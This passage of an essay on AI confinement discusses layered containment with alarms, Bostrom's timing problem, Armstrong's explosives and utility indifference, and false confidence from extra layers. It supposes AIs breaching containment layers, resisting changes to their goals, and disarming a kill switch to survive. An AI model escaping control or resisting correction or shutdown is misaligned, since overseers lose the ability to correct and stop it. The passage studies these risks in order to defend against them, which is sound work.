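These drawbacks matter less if confinement is temporary. Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, agree with the critics that it is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test AIs with better safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, an AI learns what people value and promotes it. A corrigible AI helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first attempt, and a container could prevent that attempt from being a disaster.

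Confinement works better for testing an AI than for consulting it, because testers can learn from an answer without building the dam it recommends. Layers are especially useful in testing if the staff put alarms between them. An AI that breaks through one layer risks being discovered before it reaches the next, and can't quietly save its progress for later. If the staff had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of four breaches, they would miss all four only about 6% of the time. They would also have to act on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

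Yampolskiy's earlier protocol was meant only to gain time, and how useful a delay is depends on what happens during it. *Superintelligence 13* warns that somebody less careful may release an unconstrained AI, which would overtake the confined one. Turchin adds that effective boxing could even give reckless projects an advantage, since a boxed AI can't stop them. But *Superintelligence 13* also suggests that this may be too pessimistic. If people learn to question a confined AI in the right way, it might be almost as useful as one that shared their goals, or it might help them reach a more stable situation.

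Bostrom regards confinement and similar restrictions as a short-term measure, and thinks people will eventually have to choose the AI's motivations. *Superintelligence 20*, which summarizes a later chapter of his book, describes a timing problem. An unintelligent AI may be unable to understand human values, but a superintelligent one may be able to resist changes to its goals. Confinement could help by holding an AI at a stage where it understands human values well enough but can't yet resist. It is uncertain whether that stage would exist, or how long it would last.

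Confining an AI and shaping its motivations can also support each other, so neither precaution has to make the AI safe by itself. Armstrong imagines packing explosives around the AI's cage for a gatekeeper to set off in an emergency. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to disarm them. Armstrong's method of "utility indifference" would remove that reason by adjusting the AI's goals so that it did not care whether the explosives went off.

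### False confidence

More layers could make people less careful. Turchin compares elaborate containment to a helmet that makes its wearer feel safe enough to ride faster, and fears that owners of a heavily contained AI would attempt more dangerous experiments. He gives no data on helmets, but the worry is plausible. For example, OpenAI might have been more reluctant to switch off its models' cyberattack filters if it had trusted its test environment less.

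This effect would cancel the benefit only if people took a lot of extra risk. If new layers reduce the chance of escape from 10% to 1% per experiment, the laboratory could run nine times as many experiments and still expect fewer escapes. But suppose the staff multiply the layers' failure rates and believe the chance is one in a billion. They might then run thousands of experiments, or switch on an AI they would otherwise never have built, and end up less safe than without the new layers.

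Running the same experiments with fewer layers would usually be more dangerous, so the fault lies mainly in how people use the layers. But designers should plan for people to relax, because they can predict it. The laboratory could decide which experiments to allow before it adds a layer, and approve only those it would still accept if its strongest layer failed. This would give up some of the usefulness that the extra layer was supposed to add.
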